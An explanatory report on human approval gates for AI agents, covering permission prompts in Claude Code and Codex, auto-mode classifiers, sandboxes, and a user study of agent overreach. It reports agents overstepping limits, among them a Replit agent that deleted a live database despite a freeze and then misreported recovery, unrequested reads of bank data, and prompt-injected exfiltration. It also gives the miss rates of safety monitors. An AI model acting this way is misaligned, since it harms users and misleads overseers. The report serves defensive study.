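# Human approval as a gate on what AI systems may do and become: permissions, trust tiers and limits on the speed of capability growth

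## What a gate on an AI system's powers is

Many safety designs for AI let a system gain a new power only after a person approves it or the system passes a test. The power may be as small as the right to change one file or as large as the public release of a stronger model. Some proposals also limit how fast a system may gain powers, no matter how many people approve.

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs software on someone's behalf. Suppose its owner lets it read a repository, which holds a company's source code and the history of changes to it. The agent finds a bug, writes a fix and requests the right to deploy to production, which means putting the new version on the servers that customers use. A person or a rule then has to grant or refuse that right.

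### Capability and permission

A system's capabilities are what it is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Its permissions are what its owner allows and technically enables it to do, such as writing files, spending money or using a tool. The agent asking to deploy lacks permission but probably has the capability, because deployment often takes only a few typed commands, and a model that can fix the bug can very likely type them.

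Human organisations routinely separate ability from permission. A junior engineer might know how to release the software and still need a manager's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this practice to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate each agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. The capability rating limits how much permission an agent can get. Within that limit, reviewers choose the permitted level based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who answers for a failure. The company's data engineering agent rates high on capability, but the company deliberately holds it to a lower level of permission.

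Permission, as defined here, means both that someone has allowed an action and that the system's set-up enables it, and an AI system can have one without the other. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit was on day nine of an eleven-day project at SaaStr, a company that runs events for software businesses. The user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, but it held working credentials for the live database and ran a command that wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* trace the accident to a freeze that was only an instruction, while the agent's credentials still let it change the database.

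### Gates, tiers and rate limits

A gate lets a system gain a capability or permission only if a stated condition is met. The condition can be a set of automated checks, in which case a new version that passes them goes live without anyone reviewing it. If the condition is recorded approval from a person authorized to give it, the gate is an approval requirement.

An action can change after a person approves it and before it is carried out. A UT Austin course teaches a design that stops the changed action from going ahead. For the deployment, the agent prepares the release without carrying it out, and the software records exactly which version will go to which servers and what must still be true at the moment of release. The software then computes a digest from that description, a short string that changes if any detail changes. The engineer reads the description and approves that digest.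 The approval carries the engineer's identity, works once, and expires after 15 minutes in the course's example. If the engineer doesn't respond, the release doesn't go ahead. Just before the release, the software checks the conditions again and stops if any have changed. Afterwards it stores a receipt of what happened, because the agent's own account is not evidence.

Few owners would want this procedure for every action, and the course reserves it for actions with serious consequences outside the agent's own workspace:

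| Kind of effect | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reading a repository, inspecting logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Editing a working copy, running tests | Automatic, with a record of changes |
| Shared and reversible | Drafting a code change for colleagues to review | Notice to the people affected |
| External and consequential | Sending email, publishing a grade, deploying | Human approval of the exact effect |
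| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

While this table ranks actions, trust tiers rank systems into ordered levels, each with its own permissions and its own evidence required for entry. The coding agent might start in a tier where it can only propose changes, then move up to one where it can deploy to a test server once reviewers have accepted, say, fifty proposals without correction. Tiers greatly reduce the number of approvals needed because one decision permits many actions, but this also means that mistakenly promoting a system permits many actions at once.

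A rate limit is a ceiling on how much capability, or an input to it such as compute (the processing power used to train a model), may grow in a given time. Programmers also use the term for a cap on requests per minute. The limit applies regardless of the merits of a particular gain. Even if the model inside the coding agent passed every safety test, its developer could still have to wait before training a much larger one.

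### Three places where a gate can sit

A gate can control a single action or a permission. When the agent asks to deploy a release, the engineer can approve that one release or give the agent standing permission to deploy any release. These approvals carry very different risks, even though the request looks the same on the screen.

A gate can also apply to changes to the system itself, such as when the agent proposes to install a new deployment tool or rewrite its own instructions. Customers notice no immediate difference, but the change affects every later task. The reviewer therefore has to judge future behaviour, which is harder than judging a single release whose contents they can inspect.

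The largest gates come before a developer trains or deploys a stronger model, because approval there affects every user of the model and every agent that anyone builds on it. The applicant at these gates is a company. A decision to allow training has to rely on forecasts and the results of earlier models, since the new model doesn't exist yet. Before deployment, the developer can examine the finished model. Some developers have published capability thresholds for these decisions, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said stronger safeguards must be in place.

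### Where the idea comes from

The first set of rules came from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for systems that many people share. Saltzer had listed five the year before, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system (*Security Design Principles*, 2012). The most relevant here is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. That reason doesn't assume bad intentions, so it applies to a coding agent whatever one believes about its motives.

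Several of their other principles can be read as advice on building gates. The default should be no access, because people soon notice a mistaken refusal but may not notice mistaken access for a long time. The system should check every access, and designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering an earlier check, such as a "don't ask again" button. Where feasible, a lock should need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens it. UT Austin's two-person rule for destructive actions applies this principle.

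Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a term for something close to an approval requirement. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which allows for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Confusingly for a modern reader, the same glossary defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object, which this report would call a kind of permission.

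They also saw a difficulty that arises again with agents that modify themselves. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, a coding agent that may not deploy code but may edit its own permission settings can in effect deploy it.

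In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, became known for its ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting without involving anyone. Approval falls in the middle. At one level the computer acts only if the person agrees, and at the next it acts unless the person objects in time. If the person isn't paying attention, the computer does not act at the first of these levels but does at the second.

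A single scale turned out to be too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of function that can be automated to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The coding agent could read logs and diagnose faults alone but still need approval before changing anything on a server. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do, as well as taking work away from them. The engineer who used to write the fix now reviews it.

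The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought ability itself under control in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He was concerned with an AI far more able than any human, which people might be unable to restrain once it existed, so the controls had to be in place beforehand. He called one family of them capability control. Danaher, in a summary of the chapter for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes four methods:

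- Boxing restricts the channels through which the AI can affect the world or exchange information with it.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- Stunting holds back its hardware, memory or data. Too much leaves a useless program, and too little leaves one that can overcome the handicap.
- Tripwires shut the project down if a test or detector finds something alarming.

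Tripwires are the closest precursor to the larger gates. In one version Bostrom describes, developers test the AI's abilities regularly and shut it down if it gains a new ability, comes near some threshold, or improves too quickly. Thresholds are still used in developers' safety policies, and proposals for rate limits still address speed. Bostrom's tripwire ends the project, so it is stricter than most gates, which only delay a project until someone produces better evidence or stronger safeguards.

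### The case for gates and the case against

Gates limit the damage a mistake can do. If an agent misreads its task while it can only edit a working copy, an engineer discards an afternoon's changes; with production access, the same misreading could take a shop offline. Gates also let the owner see how the agent handles small jobs before trusting it with a large one, and withdraw permissions later. Zheng and colleagues count this last point as an advantage of rating permission separately from capability, because an organisation can reduce what an agent may do without reassessing what it can do. But withdrawing a permission only prevents further actions and doesn't undo earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues treat changes that a coding agent commits to a repository as reversible, and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Where the first error could be disastrous, the check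 has to come before the action, and a good record on small tasks is rather weak evidence that the agent will act safely.

But gates also interrupt work. The agent has to wait for an answer, and somebody has to break off from other work to give one. The approval may also be a poor check. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces whose operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. A person who approves the requests of a usually reliable agent is in much the same position, and their attention tends to fade as the requests pile up, which is known as approval fatigue. In Danaher's account for IEET, Bostrom also worried that a clever enough AI might manipulate its human gatekeepers, and that developers might lose patience with tripwires that keep interrupting them. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online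 reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the objection that someone else's unconstrained AI may overtake a controlled one, so that control delays the problem without solving it. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful, or might help to bring about a more stable situation. The objection seems much stronger for large gates than for small ones. A company loses little when its agent waits ten minutes to deploy, but a developer that waits a year to train its next model could lose its place in the market.

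### Four questions for every case

How far these arguments hold depends on the gate, so the same four questions apply to each case:

1. What is gated?
2. Who decides, and on what evidence?
3. What does the gate cost in delay and attention?
4. How can someone withdraw the power afterwards?

The first three answers are fairly easy for the deployment request. The gate covers one release of one version. An engineer decides based on the code changes and the test results. The review takes a few minutes of the engineer's time, and the release is also delayed for however long the request sits unread.

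Withdrawing permission is awkward when it is already in use. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it must either let the user finish, which may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, or cut the user off at once and disrupt the work. An engineer who cancels the agent's access halfway through a release may likewise leave some servers on the new version and some on the old. Withdrawing approval for a model that thousands of businesses already rely on would be far more disruptive.

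The cases are ordered from the smallest gate to the largest. The first is a single permission prompt in a coding agent. The next are agents that earn autonomy or alter themselves, the licensing of driverless cars and medical software, and developers' rules for their strongest models. The last are proposed limits on the pace of the whole field.

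## Permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. They can run on a programmer's computer with the programmer's access to its files, and both can stop to ask for approval before an action. Programmers call this request a permission prompt, and it usually applies to one action at a time.

### One tool call, step by step

A language model can't run anything by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run the command `npm test`", and a program called the harness decides whether to carry it out. The approval gate is in the harness because a model may ignore its instructions, as Replit's agent did at SaaStr. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's written instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what Claude Code allows.

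Suppose the agent asks to run `npm test`, which starts a software project's tests. Claude Code works through these checks:

1. It runs any hooks, which are small programs the owner has added to inspect tool calls. A hook can refuse the call, but Anthropic designed the system so that a hook's approval doesn't skip the deny and ask rules.
2. It looks for a deny rule that matches the call. If it finds one, it blocks the call.
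3. It looks for an ask rule. If one matches, the programmer gets a prompt.
4. It looks for an allow rule. If one matches, the command runs without a prompt.
5. If no rule settles the question, the session's permission mode does.

Deny rules are checked first, so a broad denial always overrides a narrow permission. An owner who denies every command to Amazon's cloud service can't make an exception for listing files there. This is inconvenient, but it also prevents a forgotten allow rule from letting a denied command through. When one line chains several commands together, every command needs permission, and a single denied command blocks the whole line.

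The permission modes differ in how much they leave to the programmer, as Anthropic describes them:

| Mode | What runs without asking the programmer |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands inside the project folder |
| Plan | Exploration, while edits wait for approval of a plan |
| Auto | Most actions, with a second model reviewing the riskier ones |
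| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, though deny rules still apply |

In Manual mode, the prompt for `npm test` shows the command and a short description. The programmer can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the programmer gives a reason for refusing, the agent reads it and carries on with the task; otherwise the agent normally stops.

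*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compares the controls in six harnesses. Codex lets the agent change files inside the project without asking and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex can ask the user for permission to rerun it outside. Claude Code in Manual mode asks before it writes to the project, and its sandbox is optional. A prompt in Codex is therefore more likely than one in Claude Code to be a request to act outside the sandbox.

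### How permanent approvals add up

An approval can last for one action, for the session, or permanently. In Claude Code, a standing approval to edit files ends with the session, but choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that Codex also separates one-off approvals from broader ones.

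An engineer might permanently approve three commands on different days of the same week: one that runs tests, one that saves changes and one that runs Python programs. Each approval removes an interruption and looks reasonable by itself. Claude Code offers the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. But the engineer never decides whether an agent should hold all three permissions at once. The Python rule alone is very broad, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs.

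Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, use the term "scope creep" for the way clicks on "always allow" keep widening an agent's permissions, with no systematic mechanism for narrowing them again. Withdrawing a permission is technically easy. In Claude Code, the programmer can delete a rule from a list, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call. But the programmer has to think of doing this, and nothing in a normal working day prompts them to.

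Many users have accumulated broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that have much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

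People's choices at permission prompts may not reflect what they want. In Salerno and colleagues' interviews, programmers described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or because of a deadline. A system that learns from past clicks could therefore treat these approvals as evidence of trust and give an agent permissions that its owner would refuse after considering them carefully.

### How closely people look

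Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the prompt did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue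 predicts.

The testers were not protecting their own code and may have assumed the test environment was safe, so working programmers could well stop more dangerous commands. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts. Even so, a gate that stops fewer than one clearly dangerous command in seven would need to stop several times as many in real use before anyone should rely on it.

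Programmers give a more favourable account of themselves. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, asking how well they understood their agents and how they answered permission requests. They turned the themes into a survey, which 115 people completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions on permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.
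- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
- 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect.
- 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% are more willing when the agent works in an isolated environment.
- 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights.

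The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. They described their own behaviour, and nobody checked their accounts against logs. The accounts are better evidence of what people try to judge than of what they do. Respondents cared about how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and whether they could undo it. A prompt that displays only a command gives them little help in judging the last two. The next section describes an experiment with 113 participants that tests whether approval stops an agent that oversteps.

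Some interviewees ran into trouble after they had approved or refused a request. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, since an agent that responds to a refusal by trying another way may be doing what its designers intended.

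Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the rise to growing trust, but notes that Claude Code then required approval of every action by default, so some users may have been changing a setting they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

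Experienced users don't stop supervising, though. According to a summary of the same research on jc-aiwiki, users interrupt the agent at a rate of 5% after about ten sessions and around 9% once they are experienced. If that is right, they are replacing approval before each step with watching and stepping in. This works for mistakes that develop slowly, but much less well for a deletion that takes a second.

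### What 290 reports of damage show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The set included 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had occurred, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's output.

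They named the model, the harness and the user's review as causes, often more than one per report. The model was a cause in 168 reports, usually because it took a wrong action, and the harness was a cause in 218. User review was a cause in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, where users had let actions through without looking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough to decide, with some reports in both groups.

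So in most of the cases involving user review, nobody had reviewed the action. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems make each other worse, because people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret switch the prompts off. A request to run an installation script, for example, shows the script's name but not what it does. In a Codex prompt they reproduce, the user has to work out from several lines of dense shell code that the command would change one word in one file.

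The reports can't show how often agents cause damage or which product is safer, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, and people rarely file a report when a prompt works. But undoing an action is a poor substitute for stopping it, because in 40% of the incidents and attacks where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, it was at least partly permanent.

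Their remedy is a file system called YoloFS, which shows users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files the agent created, altered or deleted, and gets a prompt during the work only when the agent touches something sensitive, such as a password file. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. But staging covers only files, so it can't recall an email the agent has sent or undo its reading of a password.

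### A sandbox that fixes what the agent can touch

One way to reduce permission prompts is to set in advance which files and network addresses the agent can reach. The agent works freely within those limits, and the harness asks the user for approval only when the agent needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced this arrangement, called sandboxing, for Claude Code. In internal use, Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

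That figure measures interruptions among one company's staff and doesn't directly show how much damage the sandbox prevented. Still, fewer prompts should leave more attention for each one that remains. A sandbox's limits also don't weaken with fatigue, which is why Anthropic now argues for fixed limits on files, network and execution rather than relying only on prompts or on the model's good behaviour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

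A sandbox can still restrict too little or too much. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file tools and connections to outside services run directly on the computer. Anthropic also warns that a sandbox with network access can leak anything the agent can read. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that fitted the work badly, for instance by blocking a project's tests or its access to a graphics processor. The harness then offers to run the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers recreate the approval fatigue that the sandbox was meant to prevent, and some users turn the sandbox off.

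### Approval of a whole plan

A programmer can also review the agent's plan once, before it starts making changes. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and explores, then writes a plan. Edits are normally blocked until the programmer approves it. The programmer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with comments.

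Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows the purpose and order of the steps, which a single command does not. But a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance about safety.

Approving a plan in Claude Code switches the session into another permission mode. The plan doesn't become a list of permitted actions, so some other safeguard has to catch the agent if it departs from what the programmer read. In the UT Austin design, by contrast, approval covers an exact effect, and any change to the action voids the approval.

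### A model that screens actions

In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, makes most approval decisions instead of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan. Manual prompts are therefore no longer the norm in Claude Code, and an action usually has to pass the classifier's check instead.

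Anthropic's engineers designed the screening in layers. Read-only tools run immediately, as do edits inside the project, which the programmer can review afterwards. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage decides only whether to block an action, and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons through the same case and makes the final decision. Claude Code also disables very broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

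The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's explanations from the input so that the agent can't use them to win approval. They also removed the results of tool calls because those may contain prompt injections (instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file).

They tested the system on ordinary use, on real cases of overreach (actions beyond the task the agent was given), and on artificial attempts to send data out:

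| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. Without it, the classifier would block roughly one harmless action in twelve, and users would probably switch it off. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

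In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users leave such limits unstated, as they would when writing to a colleague, so the model has to infer them. Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is therefore indispensable, because only the user knows what they meant, and an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that judges it. They found that, as of April 2026, none of 21 commercial systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, but four months later one of the best-known of those systems did so by default.

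Anthropic justifies the change largely by how poorly people performed. In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers refused only six of those it allowed, so having both review every command would have blocked 943. But the commands in the study were clearly dangerous. The classifier does worse on requests whose danger depends on what the user intended, which is where a person's knowledge should help most.

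Other evidence is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in Codex's comparable Auto-review mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without any screening, so the classifier can explain little of their resistance. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

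If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the programmer. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a programmer who actually reads every request.

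### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and then ask to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is forbidden only because of where the agent got the file's contents several steps earlier.

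Their proposed design keeps a record of ancestry. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the system assumes that z′ may contain something from each:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources behind a file. When the agent asks to send `report.csv`, a monitor compares the file's sources with the user's original limits and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The monitor uses the actions the system recorded, never the agent's account of them.

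To find out how to present this history to people, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
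| Those details, the user's limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. If a summary is wrong, a reviewer who trusts it is worse off than one who reads the log.

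The monitor did better when it blocked actions itself. In simulated attacks on two small open models, it cut the runs that ended in a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When Hossain and colleagues removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, the share of violations it caught that depended on those steps fell from 86% to 20%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has part of that memory. It sees earlier tool calls but not their results, so it can lose track of where data came from.

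Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times in this study, a reviewer would need about 27 minutes to answer a hundred short prompts and about 55 minutes to answer a hundred of the consequence screens. Few programmers would accept that for routine commands. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor decide the cases it can and sending people the unknown ones, with the missing evidence stated on the screen.

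## An experiment on whether human approval stops an agent that oversteps

An approval requirement protects people only if they refuse the requests they ought to refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that ran their errands and also tried several things nobody had asked for.

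### A day with seven unrequested actions

The scripted day contained 18 actions across a morning of email, an afternoon trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. Eleven served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and reading the user's bank transactions and private messages. Yan described every action in plain language, so participants didn't have to decipher commands as programmers do.

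Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action (34 people).** The assistant stopped before all 18 actions, and the participant chose "allow" or "deny".
- **Screening by a model (44 people).** A language model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant. Yan generated these decisions in advance, so everyone in the group saw the same ten requests.
- **Rules written by the user (35 people).** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions that fitted none of these, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

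| | Approval of every action | Screening by a model | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing any rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Even the people who saw every action approved two in five of those they should have stopped. They stopped the other three in five and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so they were neither approving everything nor refusing at random. The screening group completed 96.9% of the required actions, and completion was also high among people with their own rules.

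After adjusting for differences between actions and for the order in which they appeared, Yan estimates that the users' rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The gap from model screening was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap remained statistically reliable under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons that Yan added after seeing the data.

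### Whether an approved action is still overreach

Nearly everyone agreed to the airport call. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people allowed it, as did 37 of 44 in the screening group and all 31 people whose own rules sent it to them for approval. It's hard to call this a failure, because the call cost nothing and might have been useful, and someone who knowingly approves an unrequested action has authorised it. Yan labels an action overreach if it departs from the original request, whether or not it does harm. Without the airport call, the group asked to approve every action allowed 32% of the overreach instead of 40%.

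The bank transactions are a better test. The assistant proposed to read them to help with the trip budget, although nobody had asked it to, and reading private data can't be undone. Even so, 12 of the 34 people asked to approve every action allowed it, as did 18 of the 44 with model screening and 15 of the 23 who got a prompt under their own rules.

Some of these approvals also contradicted what participants had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about first, or never do. In the group with rules, 56 overreach prompts concerned the kinds of action that the participant had said an assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Yan didn't collect their reasons, and they may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Still, the result gives little support to the idea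 that people apply settled preferences when they answer a prompt.

### Why the users' own rules protected them less

When participants wrote rules in advance, they mostly put the decision off. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. Advance rules should help because people set them calmly and without an agent waiting for an answer, but an "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent is waiting.

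The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 prompted participants for a decision, and they approved 133 and refused 66. So a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

At those prompts, people approved 66.8% of the overreach, far more than in the other two groups. Selection may explain part of this, because someone who had chosen "never" for private information would probably have refused a prompt about bank transactions but didn't see one. But selection can't explain the difference in final outcomes, which include everybody. The assistant read the bank transactions of 17 of the 35 people with rules, counting two who had allowed such access in advance, against 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve every action. People who have written rules may assume that any request reaching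 them has already passed a check, but the experiment can't test that explanation.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Spending, sending and deleting each included both required actions and overreach, so a firm rule would have blocked something useful or allowed something unwanted. But both actions involving private information were overreach, and "never" would have stopped them without affecting the errands. Only ten people chose "never" for private information, though they couldn't have known which actions would come up.

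Yan suggests showing users examples of the requests that an "ask" rule would send them, and using their decisions to offer narrower rules, such as permission to message one particular person. Another suggestion is a short countdown before a reversible action runs, so the user can cancel it. This is one level more automated than approval on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so it suits only actions that are easy to undo.

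A real product would also have to work out which rule covers which tool. Yan built a working version in which a language model sorts tools by their descriptions, and simulated "never" rules on 120 tools. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan sorted the tools by hand for the experiment, so participants' rules worked better than they would have with this model.

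Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between groups. A company therefore could not have learned which design protected its users by asking them whether they felt in control.

### How far the result carries

Participants could not lose money, data or a friend's goodwill, so they may have approved actions more freely than they would have with their own accounts. On the other hand, Yan had told them to supervise the assistant, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. Real users have other work to do and probably see bad requests much less often, which makes it harder to stay alert. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after weeks of prompts.

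Yan, the study's only author, had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review, but participants gave informed consent. Yan publicly preregistered the outcomes, exclusions and main models before collecting the data. The analyses of how people wrote rules and answered prompts were exploratory.

Recruitment was also uneven. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was smaller. These late recruits didn't create the result, because the gap between rules and approval of every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, in the original random sample. The rules group in that sample had only 16 people.

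The screening group's 53.9% needs more caution. Yan's model happened to escalate all seven overreach actions, so the figure measures only how often people refused them. If it had missed 17% of the overreach, as Anthropic's classifier did, and people had refused at the same rate, the design would have blocked about 45%.

Having fewer prompts did not make people stricter either. The screening group spent about 12 seconds per prompt, against 7.9 seconds for people asked to approve everything, but refused no more of the overreach. They may have taken longer only because the model had removed the easy requests. Approval fatigue probably had too little time to develop for screening to show much benefit.

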